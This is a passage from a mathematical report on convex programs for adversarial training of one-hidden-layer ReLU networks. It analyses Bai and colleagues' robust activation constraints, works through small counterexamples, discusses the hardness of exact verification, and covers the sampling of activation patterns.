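$$\min_{v,w}\;\max_{\Delta}\;\ell\Bigl(\sum_{i}D_i(X+\Delta)(v_i-w_i),\;y\Bigr)+\beta\sum_{i}\bigl(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\bigr)$$

with the old constraints $(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0$ and $(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge0$. These constraints make $D_i$ the correct pattern on the clean inputs only. Suppose a perturbation carries $x_k$ across the boundary where a unit switches. If the unit was active, it now outputs zero, but the formula gives a negative number. If it was inactive, it now outputs a positive number, but the formula still gives zero.

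Take three inputs on a line, $-2$, $0$ and $2$, with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, and let $\epsilon=0.5$. The attacker can move each input anywhere within its own interval: $[-2.5,-1.5]$, $[-0.5,0.5]$ or $[1.5,2.5]$. As before, a unit with weights $(a,b)$ outputs $(ax+b)_+$, and the attacker may not change the constant coordinate. Now consider

$$f(x)=\tfrac43|x|-1 ,$$

with the vectors $v=(\tfrac43,0)$ for the pattern "active on 2", $v=(-\tfrac43,0)$ for the pattern "active on −2", and $w=(0,1)$ for the pattern "active on all three". All the clean constraints hold. At the point $0$, both sloping units count as inactive, so the formula gives $-1$ for every perturbation and the margin is always 1. At $2$, the worst perturbed input is $1.5$, where the margin is again 1, and the same holds at $-1.5$. The naive program therefore assigns this network a robust hinge loss of zero. But the true output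 at $0.5$ is $\tfrac23-1=-\tfrac13$, so the margin there is only $\tfrac13$ and the true robust hinge loss at the middle point is $\tfrac23$.

The error can be arbitrarily large. The network $4|x|-1$ also has zero loss under the naive program, although it outputs $+1$ at $x=0.5$ and so misclassifies a permitted perturbation of the middle point.

Bai and colleagues discuss two weaker repairs in their proof. The first confines the attacker to perturbations that leave every pattern unchanged. The second leaves the attacker free but imposes the activation conditions only at the perturbation that maximises the linear formula. Both can miss the most damaging attack, and $\tfrac43|x|-1$ passes both. Under the first, the attacker has to stay at $0$, because any move away from it switches on one of the sloping units. Under the second, staying at $0$ already maximises the formula, which is constant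 on the middle interval, and the activation conditions hold there.

### Patterns that hold over the whole perturbation set

The repair that works comes from robust optimisation, a branch of optimisation that deals with uncertain data by requiring each constraint to hold for every value the data might take. Here that means

$$(2D_i-I)(X+\Delta)v_i\ge0\quad\text{for every permitted }\Delta ,$$

and the same for $w_i$. Written like this, it is an infinite list of inequalities, but for each unit and training point only the worst one matters. Let $e$ be $+1$ if the pattern $D_i$ marks the unit as active on $x_k$, and $-1$ if it does not. The unit keeps its state over the whole box around $x_k$ if

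$$e\,(x_k+\delta)\cdot v_i\ge0\quad\text{whenever }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The left-hand side is linear in $\delta$, so the dual-norm formula from the linear classifier applies. The attacker can lower it by at most $\epsilon\|v_i\|_1$, using $\delta=-\epsilon\,e\,\operatorname{sgn}(v_i)$. (The minus sign is missing from the published proof, but the resulting constraint is correct.) Doing this for every training point gives the robust activation constraints:

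$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge\epsilon\|v_i\|_1,\qquad(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge\epsilon\|w_i\|_1 .$$

The left-hand side of each constraint is a list of $n$ numbers, all of which must be at least as large as the single number on the right. The vectors that satisfy such a constraint form a convex set, because the constraint bounds a norm by linear functions. When the norm is the sum of absolute values, a solver can turn the constraint into linear inequalities by adding one variable for the size of each weight.

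A unit with weights $v$ switches on or off at the plane $v\cdot x=0$, and the max-norm distance from $x_k$ to this plane is $|v\cdot x_k|/\|v\|_1$. The constraint requires each training point to lie on the side its pattern prescribes, at least $\epsilon$ from the plane. The plane may touch the box around a training point but may not cut through it, so no unit switches inside any box and the network is affine (linear plus a constant) on each one. Each hidden unit works like a linear classifier that divides the training points into two groups, whatever their labels, with a margin of at least $\epsilon$ on both sides. The length of $v$ doesn't matter, since doubling $v$ doubles both sides of the constraint.

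### The constant coordinate

The constant coordinate lets the switching planes sit anywhere. Without it, they would all have to pass through the origin. If all the coordinates of some training point were smaller than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the origin would lie inside that point's box. Every plane through the origin would then cut the box, and the only network left would be the zero network.

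The attacker cannot change this coordinate, so its weight must stay out of the norm. For a unit with input weights $a$ and offset $b$, the constraint at $x_k$ is

$$\pm(a\cdot x_k+b)\ge\epsilon\|a\|_1 ,$$

with a plus sign if the unit is active there. From here on, $\|\cdot\|_1$ in an attack term leaves out the offset, while the norms in the weight-decay term still include it. Bai and colleagues add the constant as a column of ones in $X$ but do not exempt it from the perturbation. Taken literally, their formulas would also charge $\epsilon|b|$ for the offset, as if the attacker could change the constant.

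### Which patterns to include

When the attacker perturbs the data, new activation patterns can appear. For example, if the intervals around two points on a line overlap, the attacker can swap the points' order, which can let a unit produce a pattern that was impossible on the clean data. Bai and colleagues therefore list every pattern that some unit produces on some permitted version of the data. They write $\widehat P$ for the number of these patterns, which is at most $2^n$, and expect it to be close to $P$, the number of patterns on the clean data, when $\epsilon$ is small. For the hinge loss, they need to look only at the corners of the boxes, because the worst attack always lies at a corner.

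But the robust constraints make the extra patterns unnecessary. Suppose a vector $v$ satisfies them for some pattern $D_i$ and has a nonzero weight on at least one perturbable coordinate. Then $\epsilon\|v\|_1$ is positive, so every entry of $(2D_i-I)Xv$ is positive, and $D_i$ is the pattern that $v$ produces on the clean data. If $v$ uses only the constant coordinate, its unit is active on all the points or on none, and these patterns also occur on the clean data. The exact program can therefore use the same $P$ patterns as ordinary training.

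### The convex adversarial program

With the robust constraints in place, one can put the worst case into the objective:

$$\min_{v,w}\;\max_{\Delta}\;\ell\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_i(X+\Delta)(v_i-w_i),\;y\Bigr)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\bigl(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\bigr)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge\epsilon\|v_i\|_1,\quad(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge\epsilon\|w_i\|_1\quad\text{for every }i.$$

For any fixed $\Delta$ the loss is a convex function of $v$ and $w$, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so the program is convex even without a formula for the inner maximum. When $\epsilon=0$ it reduces to the standard convex program.

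A solution turns into a network as before, with one balanced hidden unit per non-zero vector. Since no unit switches inside a box, the formula in the objective equals this network's output at every permitted perturbation of every training point. The program's value is therefore the network's robust loss plus its weight decay, so the program's optimum cannot be lower than that of the original adversarial training problem, provided the original network has at least as many hidden units as the solution has non-zero vectors.

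The convex program's minimum loss can be higher than that of the original adversarial training problem, because its constraints rule out networks in which a ReLU switches on or off inside the box of allowed perturbations around a training point. *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*, the conference version by Bai, Gautam and colleagues, separates the two halves of the problem most clearly. The inner maximisation is exact, and any gap comes from searching a smaller set of networks.

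Bai and colleagues also checked the equality numerically. They trained a network on 34 random points in the plane with $\epsilon=0.08$, picked one at random, and plotted the difference between the convex formula and the network's loss for perturbations of size up to 0.3. The difference was zero throughout the box of radius 0.08. Outside it, the constraints no longer guarantee that the formula describes the network.

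### The hinge loss in closed form

On the box around $x_k$, the network is $f(x)=s_k\cdot x$ with a single slope vector

$$s_k=\sum_{i=1}^{P}d_{ik}(v_i-w_i),$$

where $d_{ik}$ is the $k$-th diagonal entry of $D_i$. This adds up the units that are active on $x_k$, counting those with negative output weights as negative. Each training point now faces a linear classifier of its own. The attacker can lower its margin by exactly $\epsilon\|s_k\|_1$, and since the points have separate budgets, one can work out the worst case for each of them independently. The program for the hinge loss becomes

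$$\min_{v,w}\;\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(1-y_k\,s_k\cdot x_k+\epsilon\|s_k\|_1\bigr)_+ +\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\bigl(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\bigr)$$

under the same robust activation constraints. Nothing remains of the inner maximisation except a norm. Since the slope $s_k$ is linear in the variables, the objective is convex for the same reason as in the linear case.

The worst perturbation is

$$\delta_k^\star=-\epsilon\,y_k\,\operatorname{sgn}(s_k),$$

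the same as for a linear classifier with weights $s_k$. It always reaches a corner of the box, apart from coordinates with zero slope, where the move makes no difference.

This is also the FGSM step on $-yf(x)$. For a network from the convex adversarial program, a single gradient step therefore finds the worst-case perturbation at every training point, so more steps or random restarts cannot improve the attack. A unit may switch on or off within $\epsilon$ of a test input, so a single step can miss the worst case there, as it can for any other ReLU network.

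### Cross-entropy, squared loss and other norms

As the attacker moves the input through the box, the network's output takes every value in the interval from $s_k\cdot x_k-\epsilon\|s_k\|_1$ to $s_k\cdot x_k+\epsilon\|s_k\|_1$. A convex loss is largest at one end of this interval, so finding the closed form for another convex loss only requires determining which end.

Cross-entropy is a common classification loss that penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. In the scaling that Bai and colleagues use, with labels rewritten as $\pm1$, it is $\log(1+e^{-2y f(x)})$. It falls as the margin rises, so the attacker chooses the same perturbation as for the hinge loss, and the robust loss at $x_k$ is

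$$\log\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(-2y_k\,s_k\cdot x_k+2\epsilon\|s_k\|_1\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Their statement of this program has a sign error. With their labels 0 and 1, the term multiplying the network's output should be $-(2y_k-1)$, as the last steps of their proof show, but the printed program has $+(2y_k-1)$. Code that follows the printed version would reward the network for confident wrong answers.

For the squared loss, which suits regression, the total robust loss is

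$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(|s_k\cdot x_k-y_k|+\epsilon\|s_k\|_1\bigr)^2 ,$$

which is the formula for robust linear regression with a separate slope for each point. Bai and colleagues write it as a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem whose constraints bound the Euclidean length of a vector. They introduce one variable $z_k$ per training point, which must be at least as large as the bracket above, and a variable $a$ that takes the place of the loss in the objective. Two further conditions tie them together:

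$$z_{n+1}\ge\bigl|2a-\tfrac14\bigr|,\qquad\|z\|_2\le2a+\tfrac14 .$$

Squaring the last inequality and subtracting $(2a-\tfrac14)^2$ from both sides gives $z_1^2+\dots+z_n^2\le2a$, so $a$ is at least half the sum of the squared worst errors. Minimising $a$ then minimises the robust loss.

If the attack is bounded in another norm, the dual of that norm replaces $\|\cdot\|_1$ in both the loss and the activation constraints. Under a Euclidean bound, the boxes become balls, the attack term is $\epsilon\|s_k\|_2$, and the worst perturbation for a classifier is $-\epsilon\,y_k\,s_k/\|s_k\|_2$. The weight-decay term keeps its Euclidean norm in every case because it comes from the penalty on the weights, not the attack.

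The same method extends to the convex programs for simple convolutional networks, where each hidden unit processes small patches of an image. Bai and colleagues require the activation pattern on every patch to stay the same under every perturbation. With max pooling, which keeps only the largest response among several patches, they must also ensure that the same patch gives the largest response under every perturbation. They do this by requiring that patch's lowest possible response to be at least as large as the highest possible response of any other patch.

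### The three points solved

For the points $-2$, $0$ and $2$ with $\epsilon=0.5$, the network

$$f(x)=-1+2\,(x-0.5)_+ +2\,(-x-0.5)_+$$

satisfies all the robust constraints. It uses three non-zero vectors, and the table gives the entries of $(2D_i-I)Xv_i$ or $(2D_i-I)Xw_i$ at each training point, along with the minimum that the attacker's budget demands.

| Vector | Active on | Entry at −2 | Entry at 0 | Entry at 2 | Required minimum |
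|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v=(2,-1)$ | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| $v=(-2,-1)$ | −2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| $w=(0,1)$ | all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every entry is large enough. The two sloping units meet the requirement at $x=0$ with equality, because they switch at $0.5$ and $-0.5$, the endpoints of the middle interval.

At $x=2$, the active vectors give $s=(2,-1)-(0,1)=(2,-2)$, so the clean output is $4-2=2$. The attacker can reduce this by at most $0.5\times2=1$, leaving a margin of 1. By symmetry, the margin at $-2$ is also 1. At $0$, only the constant unit is active, so the slope is zero and the attacker cannot change the margin of 1. The robust hinge loss is therefore zero at all three points. Evaluating the network directly confirms this, since $f(1.5)=f(-1.5)=1$ and $f=-1$ on the whole middle interval.

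The other two losses treat the same network differently:

| Robust loss | At −2 and 2 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Squared | 2 | 0 |

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, however large the margin. The squared loss is large at the outer points because their target is 1 and the output is 2. To increase the squared loss, the attacker moves the input from $2$ outwards to $2.5$, where the output is 3, instead of inwards to $1.5$. This network, which suits the hinge loss, would therefore be a poor solution for the squared loss.

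If the attacker could also change the constant coordinate, the requirement for $v=(2,-1)$ would rise to $0.5\times3=1.5$, and the entry at $0$ would be too small. The constraints at $0$ and $2$ would together let the network bend between these two points only at $x=1$. With the constant exempt, the network can bend anywhere from $0.5$ to $1.5$.

The network's weight decay is $\beta(\sqrt5+\sqrt5+1)$, or about $5.47\beta$. The faulty solution $\tfrac43|x|-1$ has a weight decay of about $3.67\beta$, so the naive program would select it over the network. Ordinary training on these points gives $|x|-1$, with a weight decay of $3\beta$, but the attacker can then reduce every margin to 0.5.

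Can any network do better than $5.47\beta$ once the attacker is present? For $\beta\le0.1$ the answer is no, even among networks that bend inside the intervals. To see this, fix the attacker's moves in advance: $-2$ goes to $-1.5$, $2$ goes to $1.5$, and $0$ goes to $-0.5$ and $0.5$ with equal weight. Fixed moves can only lower the robust loss. Then attach the multipliers $\tfrac{\sqrt5}2\beta$, $(\sqrt5+1)\beta$ and $\tfrac{\sqrt5}2\beta$ to the three points, as in the duality argument for ordinary training. Their sum is $(2\sqrt5+1)\beta$, and this is a lower bound for every network if each unit $(a,b)$ of length one satisfies

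$$\Bigl|\tfrac{\sqrt5}2\bigl[(1.5a+b)_+ +(-1.5a+b)_+\bigr]-\tfrac{\sqrt5+1}2\bigl[(0.5a+b)_+ +(-0.5a+b)_+\bigr]\Bigr|\le1 .$$

Checking each piece between the points where the terms switch on shows that the inequality always holds, with equality only in the directions of the three units in the solution. So in this example the convex program recovers the true optimum of adversarial training. On other data, the restriction can prevent the program from reaching that optimum.

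### What the penalty says about regularisation

Bai and colleagues think the term $\epsilon\|s_k\|_1$ explains why adversarial training can act as a regulariser and keep a network from overfitting its training data. The term penalises steepness near the training points. As in the linear case, the hinge loss removes this penalty at points with a large enough margin. Under cross-entropy, the penalty shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

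The attack term depends only on the net slope left after the units' effects cancel, whereas weight decay adds up the sizes of all the units. For example, suppose two units with $v=(5,0)$ and $w=(4,0)$ are both active on a point. They add $9\beta$ to the weight decay penalty, but they contribute a net slope of 1, so they add only $\epsilon$ to the attack term.

Adversarial training moves the steep parts of the function away from the data and into the gaps, where the attack term does not include them, so the penalty can make the network steeper there. The robust solution for the three points is flat around $0$, but it then climbs with slope 2 because it must rise from $-1$ to $1$ between $0.5$ and $1.5$. The solution of ordinary training has slope 1.

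A network from gradient-based adversarial training, however, can bend inside the boxes, and then $\epsilon\|s_k\|_1$ only approximates the damage. The convex program's activation constraints prevent bends near the data regardless of the loss, which acts as a regulariser that ordinary adversarial training lacks. A benefit seen with the convex program could therefore come from the adversarial loss or from these constraints.

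The direct evidence comes from small tests. Bai and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.005 on Mammographic Masses, a medical dataset with five input features. The convex adversarial program averaged 82.97% accuracy on clean test data, against 79.44% for ordinary convex training. Such a small $\epsilon$ offers little protection, so the gain looks like regularisation. But plain gradient descent without an attacker reached 81.14% on the same dataset in a related test, which suggests that ordinary convex training was overfitting. Bai and colleagues did not try stronger weight decay, which might have helped just as much.

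They also fitted eight points from a one-dimensional regression problem with the squared loss. Adversarial training had a lower average test error than ordinary training for every $\epsilon$ they tried from 0.1 to 0.9, and the error was lowest near 0.3. The true function has constant stretches, so a penalty on slopes near the data suits it well. For larger $\epsilon$ the error rose because the boxes extended beyond those stretches.

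## What the ReLU program gives up

A solver can find the global optimum of the convex adversarial program, but Bai and colleagues prove only that its value is an upper bound on the optimal value of the original adversarial training problem, and the bound can be loose. On one dataset of nine points in the plane, the program returns a useless classifier, although a ReLU network with nine hidden units classifies them all correctly under every permitted attack.

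### What the upper bound means

Write $R$ for a network's robust training loss plus its weight decay. The convex program computes $R$ exactly, but only for networks whose hidden units never switch inside the perturbation set of a training point, so

$$\min_{\text{all networks}}R\;\le\;\min_{\text{permitted networks}}R ,$$

provided the original network is wide enough to hold the program's solution.

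If the program's value is lower than the true $R$ of a network trained by gradient methods, that network is not optimal, but one cannot tell from a higher value whether it is optimal. A high value also does not mean that the data are hard to classify robustly, since a good network may exist outside the permitted set.

Measuring the gap also requires a lower bound. One method is to fix the attacker's perturbations in advance, which turns the problem into ordinary training on altered data, and then solve the standard convex program. The optimum of adversarial training lies between the two bounds. In the earlier example with the points $-2$, $0$ and $2$, the bounds coincided, so the adversarial convex program was exact. Bai and colleagues derive another lower bound in their proof by restricting the attacker to perturbations that leave every activation pattern unchanged, but they do not compute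 it for any dataset.

### How the papers describe the result

The 2021 preprint by Bai and colleagues already contains the upper-bound theorem, and its main text calls the programs "convex upper-bound problems". But in the abstract they promise a way to "efficiently solve" adversarial training, and in the conclusion they claim "the first convex program for the adversarial training problem". Someone who read only those two parts would expect an exact reformulation like Pilanci and Ergen's. The wording in the 2022 paper is more accurate, with "Global convergence to an upper bound" in its list of advantages.

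The caveat is missing again from later work by Kuelbs and colleagues, who do not mention that the ReLU program is only an upper bound. They present the program as the analogue of their own program for quadratic activations, which does have the same optimal value as the problem it replaces. They also equate a ReLU network's worst output over a ball with the worst value of the linear formula, provided only that the network is wide enough. The earlier network $\tfrac43|x|-1$ shows that width is not sufficient. The equality requires the robust activation constraints, which Kuelbs and colleagues add a few lines later, and those constraints are why the program is not exact.

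### Nine points that the program cannot fit

The following example is original to this report. Eight points $p_1,\dots,p_8$ with label $+1$ are spaced evenly around the unit circle, and one point with label $-1$ is at the centre. The attacker may move each point by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.4. The positive points therefore stay at least 0.6 from the centre and the negative point stays within 0.4 of it, so no permitted attack can make the two classes overlap.

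Neighbours on the circle are $2\sin(\pi/8)\approx0.765$ apart. If a permitted unit's switching line passed between two neighbours, each would be at least 0.4 from the line, so they would be at least 0.8 apart. A permitted unit therefore cannot separate any pair of neighbours, so all eight points lie on the same side of its switching line. The centre does too, because it lies midway between opposite points. Every permitted unit is therefore active on all nine points or on none of them.

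On the data, the network is then a single affine function $f(x)=s\cdot x+c$. The eight circle points add up to zero, so their average output is $c$, which is also the output at the centre. Because the hinge loss is convex, the total loss over the nine points is at least

$$8(1-c)_+ +(1+c)_+\;\ge\;2 ,$$

even before the attacker moves. The mean hinge loss is at least $2/9$, and the constant network $f(x)=1$ attains this value. It labels every input positive and gets the centre wrong.

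Now drop the activation constraints and take

$$f(x)=-1+10\sum_{k=1}^{8}(p_k\cdot x-0.4)_+ .$$

Inside the ball around the centre, $p_k\cdot x$ never exceeds 0.4, so all eight sloping units are off and the output is $-1$. Inside the ball around $p_k$, $p_k\cdot x$ is at least 0.6, so unit $k$ alone contributes at least 2 and the output is at least 1. The robust hinge loss is therefore zero at all nine points. The network has nine hidden units, including one for the constant, so the problem does not require a wide network.

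The program excludes this network because it slightly violates the constraints, which forbid permitted attacks from switching any unit on or off, even when the switching is harmless. The line along which unit $k$ switches is at least 0.4 from seven of the nine points, but it passes within 0.307 of the two neighbours of $p_k$, so a permitted attack on either neighbour can switch the unit. This is harmless because the neighbour's own unit keeps its output above 1.

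With weight decay at realistic strengths, the program still does much worse than the nine-unit network. The network's penalty is about $87\beta$. At $\beta=10^{-4}$, the value Bai and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, the network's total objective is 0.0087, while the program's optimum is about 0.222, about 25 times higher.

The outcome depends sharply on the attack radius:

| Attack radius | Lowest mean robust hinge loss in the convex program | Lowest among all ReLU networks |
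|---|---|---|
| up to 0.354 | 0 | 0 |
| above 0.354 and below 0.5 | 2/9 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more | 2/9 | 2/9 |

These values ignore weight decay. The threshold of 0.354 comes from the widest gap a line can leave between two groups of points. Splitting off one circle point leaves a gap of 0.293, two neighbouring points 0.541, three 0.707, and four 0.383. Half of the widest gap, $\sqrt2/4\approx0.354$, is the largest radius at which the constraints allow any unit to separate the data. At that radius, the network $-1+4\sum_k(p_k\cdot x-\sqrt2/4)_+$ satisfies all the constraints and has zero robust loss.

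At radius 0.5 the positive and negative balls touch. At a shared point $z$, the losses for the two labels are at least $1-f(z)$ and $1+f(z)$, which add up to 2, so no network can have a mean loss below $2/9$. In this example the restriction does no harm when attacks are weak or too strong for any network to resist, but at strengths in between it loses all the robustness that an unrestricted network could achieve.

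At a radius of 0.4, the convex program produces a network that predicts the same class for every input, although a good robust network exists. Mądry and colleagues' small networks did the same under PGD training.

### Crowded data

By the same reasoning, a permitted unit can divide the training points of any dataset into two groups only if the convex hulls of the groups (the smallest convex sets that contain them) are at least $2\epsilon$ apart in the attacker's norm.

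In particular, every unit must have the same state at any two points less than $2\epsilon$ apart. If every pair of training points is connected by a chain of training points, each less than $2\epsilon$ from the next, the network is affine on the whole dataset and can do no more there than a linear classifier. If the data form several such clusters, the network can be nonlinear between clusters but is affine on each one.

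Extra training data can make this worse. Each new point adds a constraint on every unit, so the set of permitted units can only shrink. If we delete every second point from the circle, the program reaches zero loss at radius 0.4, using the same kind of units as before. Putting the four points back raises its optimum to $2/9$, even though their labels agree with those of their neighbours. In adversarial training without the constraints, extra points add terms to the loss but leave every unit available.

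The problem does not appear in one-dimensional examples, where a unit switches at a single point. As long as intervals with opposite labels do not overlap, all the necessary switches fit in the gaps between them, and the program can reach zero hinge loss. In the plane, a unit switches along an entire line. The part of the line between the two classes helps separate them, but the line continues beyond them and may pass through the balls around other points.

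In higher dimensions, how much a max-norm attack restricts a unit also depends on how the unit spreads its weights. The switching plane must stay at a Euclidean distance of at least $\epsilon\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2$ from every training point. This distance is $\epsilon$ for a unit that uses one coordinate and $\epsilon\sqrt d$ for a unit that weights all $d$ coordinates equally. For the shrunken CIFAR-10 images that Bai and colleagues use, with 147 numbers each and $\epsilon=10$, it ranges from 10 to about 121. The restriction therefore favours units that concentrate on few pixels. Its overall effect on image data remains unclear, because distances between images also tend to grow with the number of pixels.

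### Small perturbations

As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the program becomes the standard convex program, which is exact. Bai and colleagues remark that the gap narrows in this limit because the worst perturbations shrink to zero. They give no rate and no bound for a fixed $\epsilon$, and nobody else seems to have published one.

That reason alone is not quite enough. In ordinary training, optimal units often switch exactly at a training point, as both sloping units of $|x|-1$ do at $x=0$. The robust constraints forbid this for every positive $\epsilon$, so one must also show that a permitted unit exists nearby. The following argument, also an original calculation, shows this and gives a rate.

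Let $v$ be a vector from the solution of the standard program, with pattern $D$. Choose a vector $u$ of length one strictly inside the cone of that pattern, so that every entry of $(2D-I)Xu$ is at least some $\gamma>0$. Replace $v$ by $v+tu$. Every entry of $(2D-I)X(v+tu)$ is then at least $t\gamma$, while the robust constraint asks for at most $\epsilon(\|v\|_1+t\|u\|_1)$. It is enough to take

$$t=\frac{\epsilon\|v\|_1}{\gamma-\epsilon\|u\|_1},$$

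as long as $\epsilon\|u\|_1<\gamma$. For small $\epsilon$, this shift is proportional to $\epsilon$. Doing the same for every nonzero vector changes the predictions and the penalty by amounts proportional to $\epsilon$, and the attack term is proportional to $\epsilon$ as well. So under the hinge loss the program's optimum exceeds that of ordinary training by at most $C\epsilon$, for some constant $C$ that depends on the data. The optimum of adversarial training lies between these two, because the attacker may always choose to do nothing. The gap is therefore at most $C\epsilon$.

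The constant grows as $\gamma$ shrinks, and $\gamma$ measures how much room the data leave around a unit's switching plane. When that room is small, the bound is informative only for very small attacks. It also does not rule out a jump like the one at radius 0.354, where the argument no longer applies.

### What the training objectives show

Bai and colleagues report the final training objective in two experiments that compare the convex program with PGD training:

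| Data | $\epsilon$ | Convex adversarial program | Gradient training with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic Masses, 581 training points, 5 features | 0.12 | 0.9663 | 0.6955 |
| CIFAR-10 subset, 600 images, 147 numbers each | 10 | 0.6511 | 0.8220 |

On the medical data, the convex program did much worse than PGD training. Its objective was 0.9663, only slightly below the value of 1 for a network that outputs zero everywhere. Bai and colleagues say the higher value is expected because their program solves an upper-bound problem. The value for PGD training may be somewhat too low, since PGD can miss the worst point, but with five features the error is probably too small to close the gap.

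The restriction may not be the only cause. Bai and colleagues used a random sample of 120 activation patterns. With equally many patterns and no attacker, the convex program reached 0.2428 and gradient descent only 0.4144, so the sample was large enough for ordinary training. But under the robust constraints, a sampled pattern may allow only the zero vector, in which case it contributes nothing. The published numbers do not separate this effect from the loss that would remain with every pattern included.

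Bai and colleagues attribute the program's slightly lower accuracy on clean and FGSM inputs in this experiment to overlapping boxes. Where boxes overlap, they write, a classifier must choose between giving a neighbourhood one class and getting most of its points right, and their program tends towards one class. Any robust classifier faces this choice when the overlapping boxes have opposite labels. But the activation constraints also stop the network from bending where the boxes share a label, and the circle example shows that this alone can make it assign one class everywhere. Counting the two kinds of overlap in an experiment could show how much each contributes.

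On CIFAR-10, however, the program's value of 0.6511 is well below what PGD training reached. Since that value is only an upper bound on the optimum, gradient training had not found the best network. Solving the restricted problem to its optimum can evidently give a better result than solving the unrestricted one badly. Bai and colleagues give no lower bound, so we don't know how far 0.6511 is from the true optimum.

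### Why not compute the worst case exactly?

One could avoid the restriction by letting units switch on or off and finding the worst perturbation of every training point. Finding that perturbation is NP-hard for a general ReLU network, so the problem is thought to have no fast algorithm.

A single hidden layer is enough for this. Take any graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them, and give each node one input coordinate. Let the network compute

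$$f(x)=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}|x_i-x_j| ,\qquad |z|=(z)_+ +(-z)_+ ,$$

with two hidden units per link. Suppose the attacker starts from the origin, may move each coordinate by up to 1, and wants the largest output. Since $f$ is convex, its maximum over the box lies at a corner, where every coordinate is $1$ or $-1$. A corner splits the nodes into two groups, and each link between the groups adds 2 to the output. Finding the worst perturbation therefore means finding the split with the most links between groups. This is the maximum cut problem, a standard NP-hard problem. For a triangle the answer is easy, since at most two of its three links can run between groups and the maximum output is 4. With hundreds of nodes, no known method is fast on every graph.

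*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that there are ReLU networks for which it is NP-hard to maximise the loss over a box, and credits the result essentially to Katz and colleagues. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) shows that the problem is also NP-hard with smooth activations, for one hidden layer of sigmoid (S-shaped) units under a max-norm attack.

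Approximation can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a safe radius within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer, where $n$ is the number of neurons. The size of a perturbation here is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

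Exact verification can stay hard when the weights change slightly, so hard cases need not depend on exact weight values. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit takes at most three inputs. It adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to weights and biases that lie between $-1$ and $1$. The construction encodes a logical formula with four ReLUs per clause and leaves a margin between the two possible answers that grows with the size of the formula. With high probability, the noise is too weak to close that margin. The starting networks are worst cases, however, and trained networks may be easier to verify.

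All these results concern high-dimensional inputs. In the plane, the switching lines of $m$ units create at most $1+m(m+1)/2$ regions, and one can search each region separately. The eight sloping units in the circle example create at most 37 regions. In dimension $d$, the number of regions can grow like $m^d$. The robust activation constraints remove this search by keeping each training point's perturbation set inside a single region.

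Hardness for a given network does not prove that the best robust network is hard to find, because the best one might be easy to attack exactly. It does show that the difficulty of finding the worst perturbation forces the restriction. Suppose one fixes a large collection of hidden units in advance and trains only their output weights, with a penalty on their absolute values. The network's output is then linear in the variables, and the worst loss over any perturbation set is a maximum of convex functions. Adversarial training is therefore convex in the output weights for every $\epsilon$, with no restriction on where the units switch. But a solver must find the exact worst perturbation to evaluate this objective even once, and the maximum cut network shows how hard that can be.

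## Solving the programs at a practical size

With the robust activation constraints, a solver does not need to search for the worst perturbation, but most datasets still have far too many activation patterns to include them all. In practice, researchers solve the programs with a small random sample of patterns. Sampling adds error, and even the smaller program can be too large for a general-purpose solver.

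### Sampling the patterns

Drawing a weight vector $a$ with independent Gaussian entries and recording which training points it activates gives one pattern, $D=\operatorname{diag}(Xa\ge0)$. Pilanci and Ergen proposed this shortcut without a guarantee. Bai and colleagues repeat the draw until they have $P_s$ different patterns, then solve the program with only those. Using fewer patterns leaves a smaller set of candidate solutions, so the optimum is at or above that of the full program.

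A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the chance of drawing a pattern is the share of all directions that lie in its cone. Patterns with wider cones are therefore drawn more often. Mishkin and colleagues showed that the sampled program for ordinary training is exact if the network is wide enough and the sample contains all the patterns that at least one optimal network uses, but nobody knows those patterns in advance.

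For adversarial training, Bai and colleagues also sample patterns from perturbed data. They move each training point to a random corner of its box, record the pattern that the same vector $a$ produces there, and repeat this several times before drawing a new $a$. These extra draws may achieve little because, as shown earlier, any pattern that permits a non-zero vector under the robust constraints already occurs on the clean data. Patterns that occur only on perturbed data therefore take up places in the sample without contributing anything.

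### The guarantee

Let $p_s$ be the optimum with $P_s$ sampled patterns, and $p_{s+1}$ the optimum after one more random pattern joins them. Choose two numbers $\psi$ and $\xi$ between 0 and 1. Theorem 2.2 of Bai and colleagues states that if

$$P_s\;\ge\;\min\Bigl\{\frac{n+1}{\psi\xi}-1,\;\;\frac2\xi\bigl(n+1-\log\psi\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the first $P_s$ draws, the chance that $p_{s+1}<p_s$ is at most $\psi$. In words, once the sample is large enough, one more pattern is unlikely to lower the loss.

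The first expression comes from the dual problem, in which each pattern adds a constraint on the $n$ multipliers. The objective adds one more variable, so at most $n+1$ constraints determine the solution. Among $P_s+1$ patterns drawn in the same way, the last is no more likely than any other to be among those $n+1$. The average chance that it changes the solution is therefore at most $(n+1)/(P_s+1)$. By Markov's inequality, this chance exceeds $\psi$ with probability at most $(n+1)/(\psi(P_s+1))$, which the first condition keeps below $\xi$.

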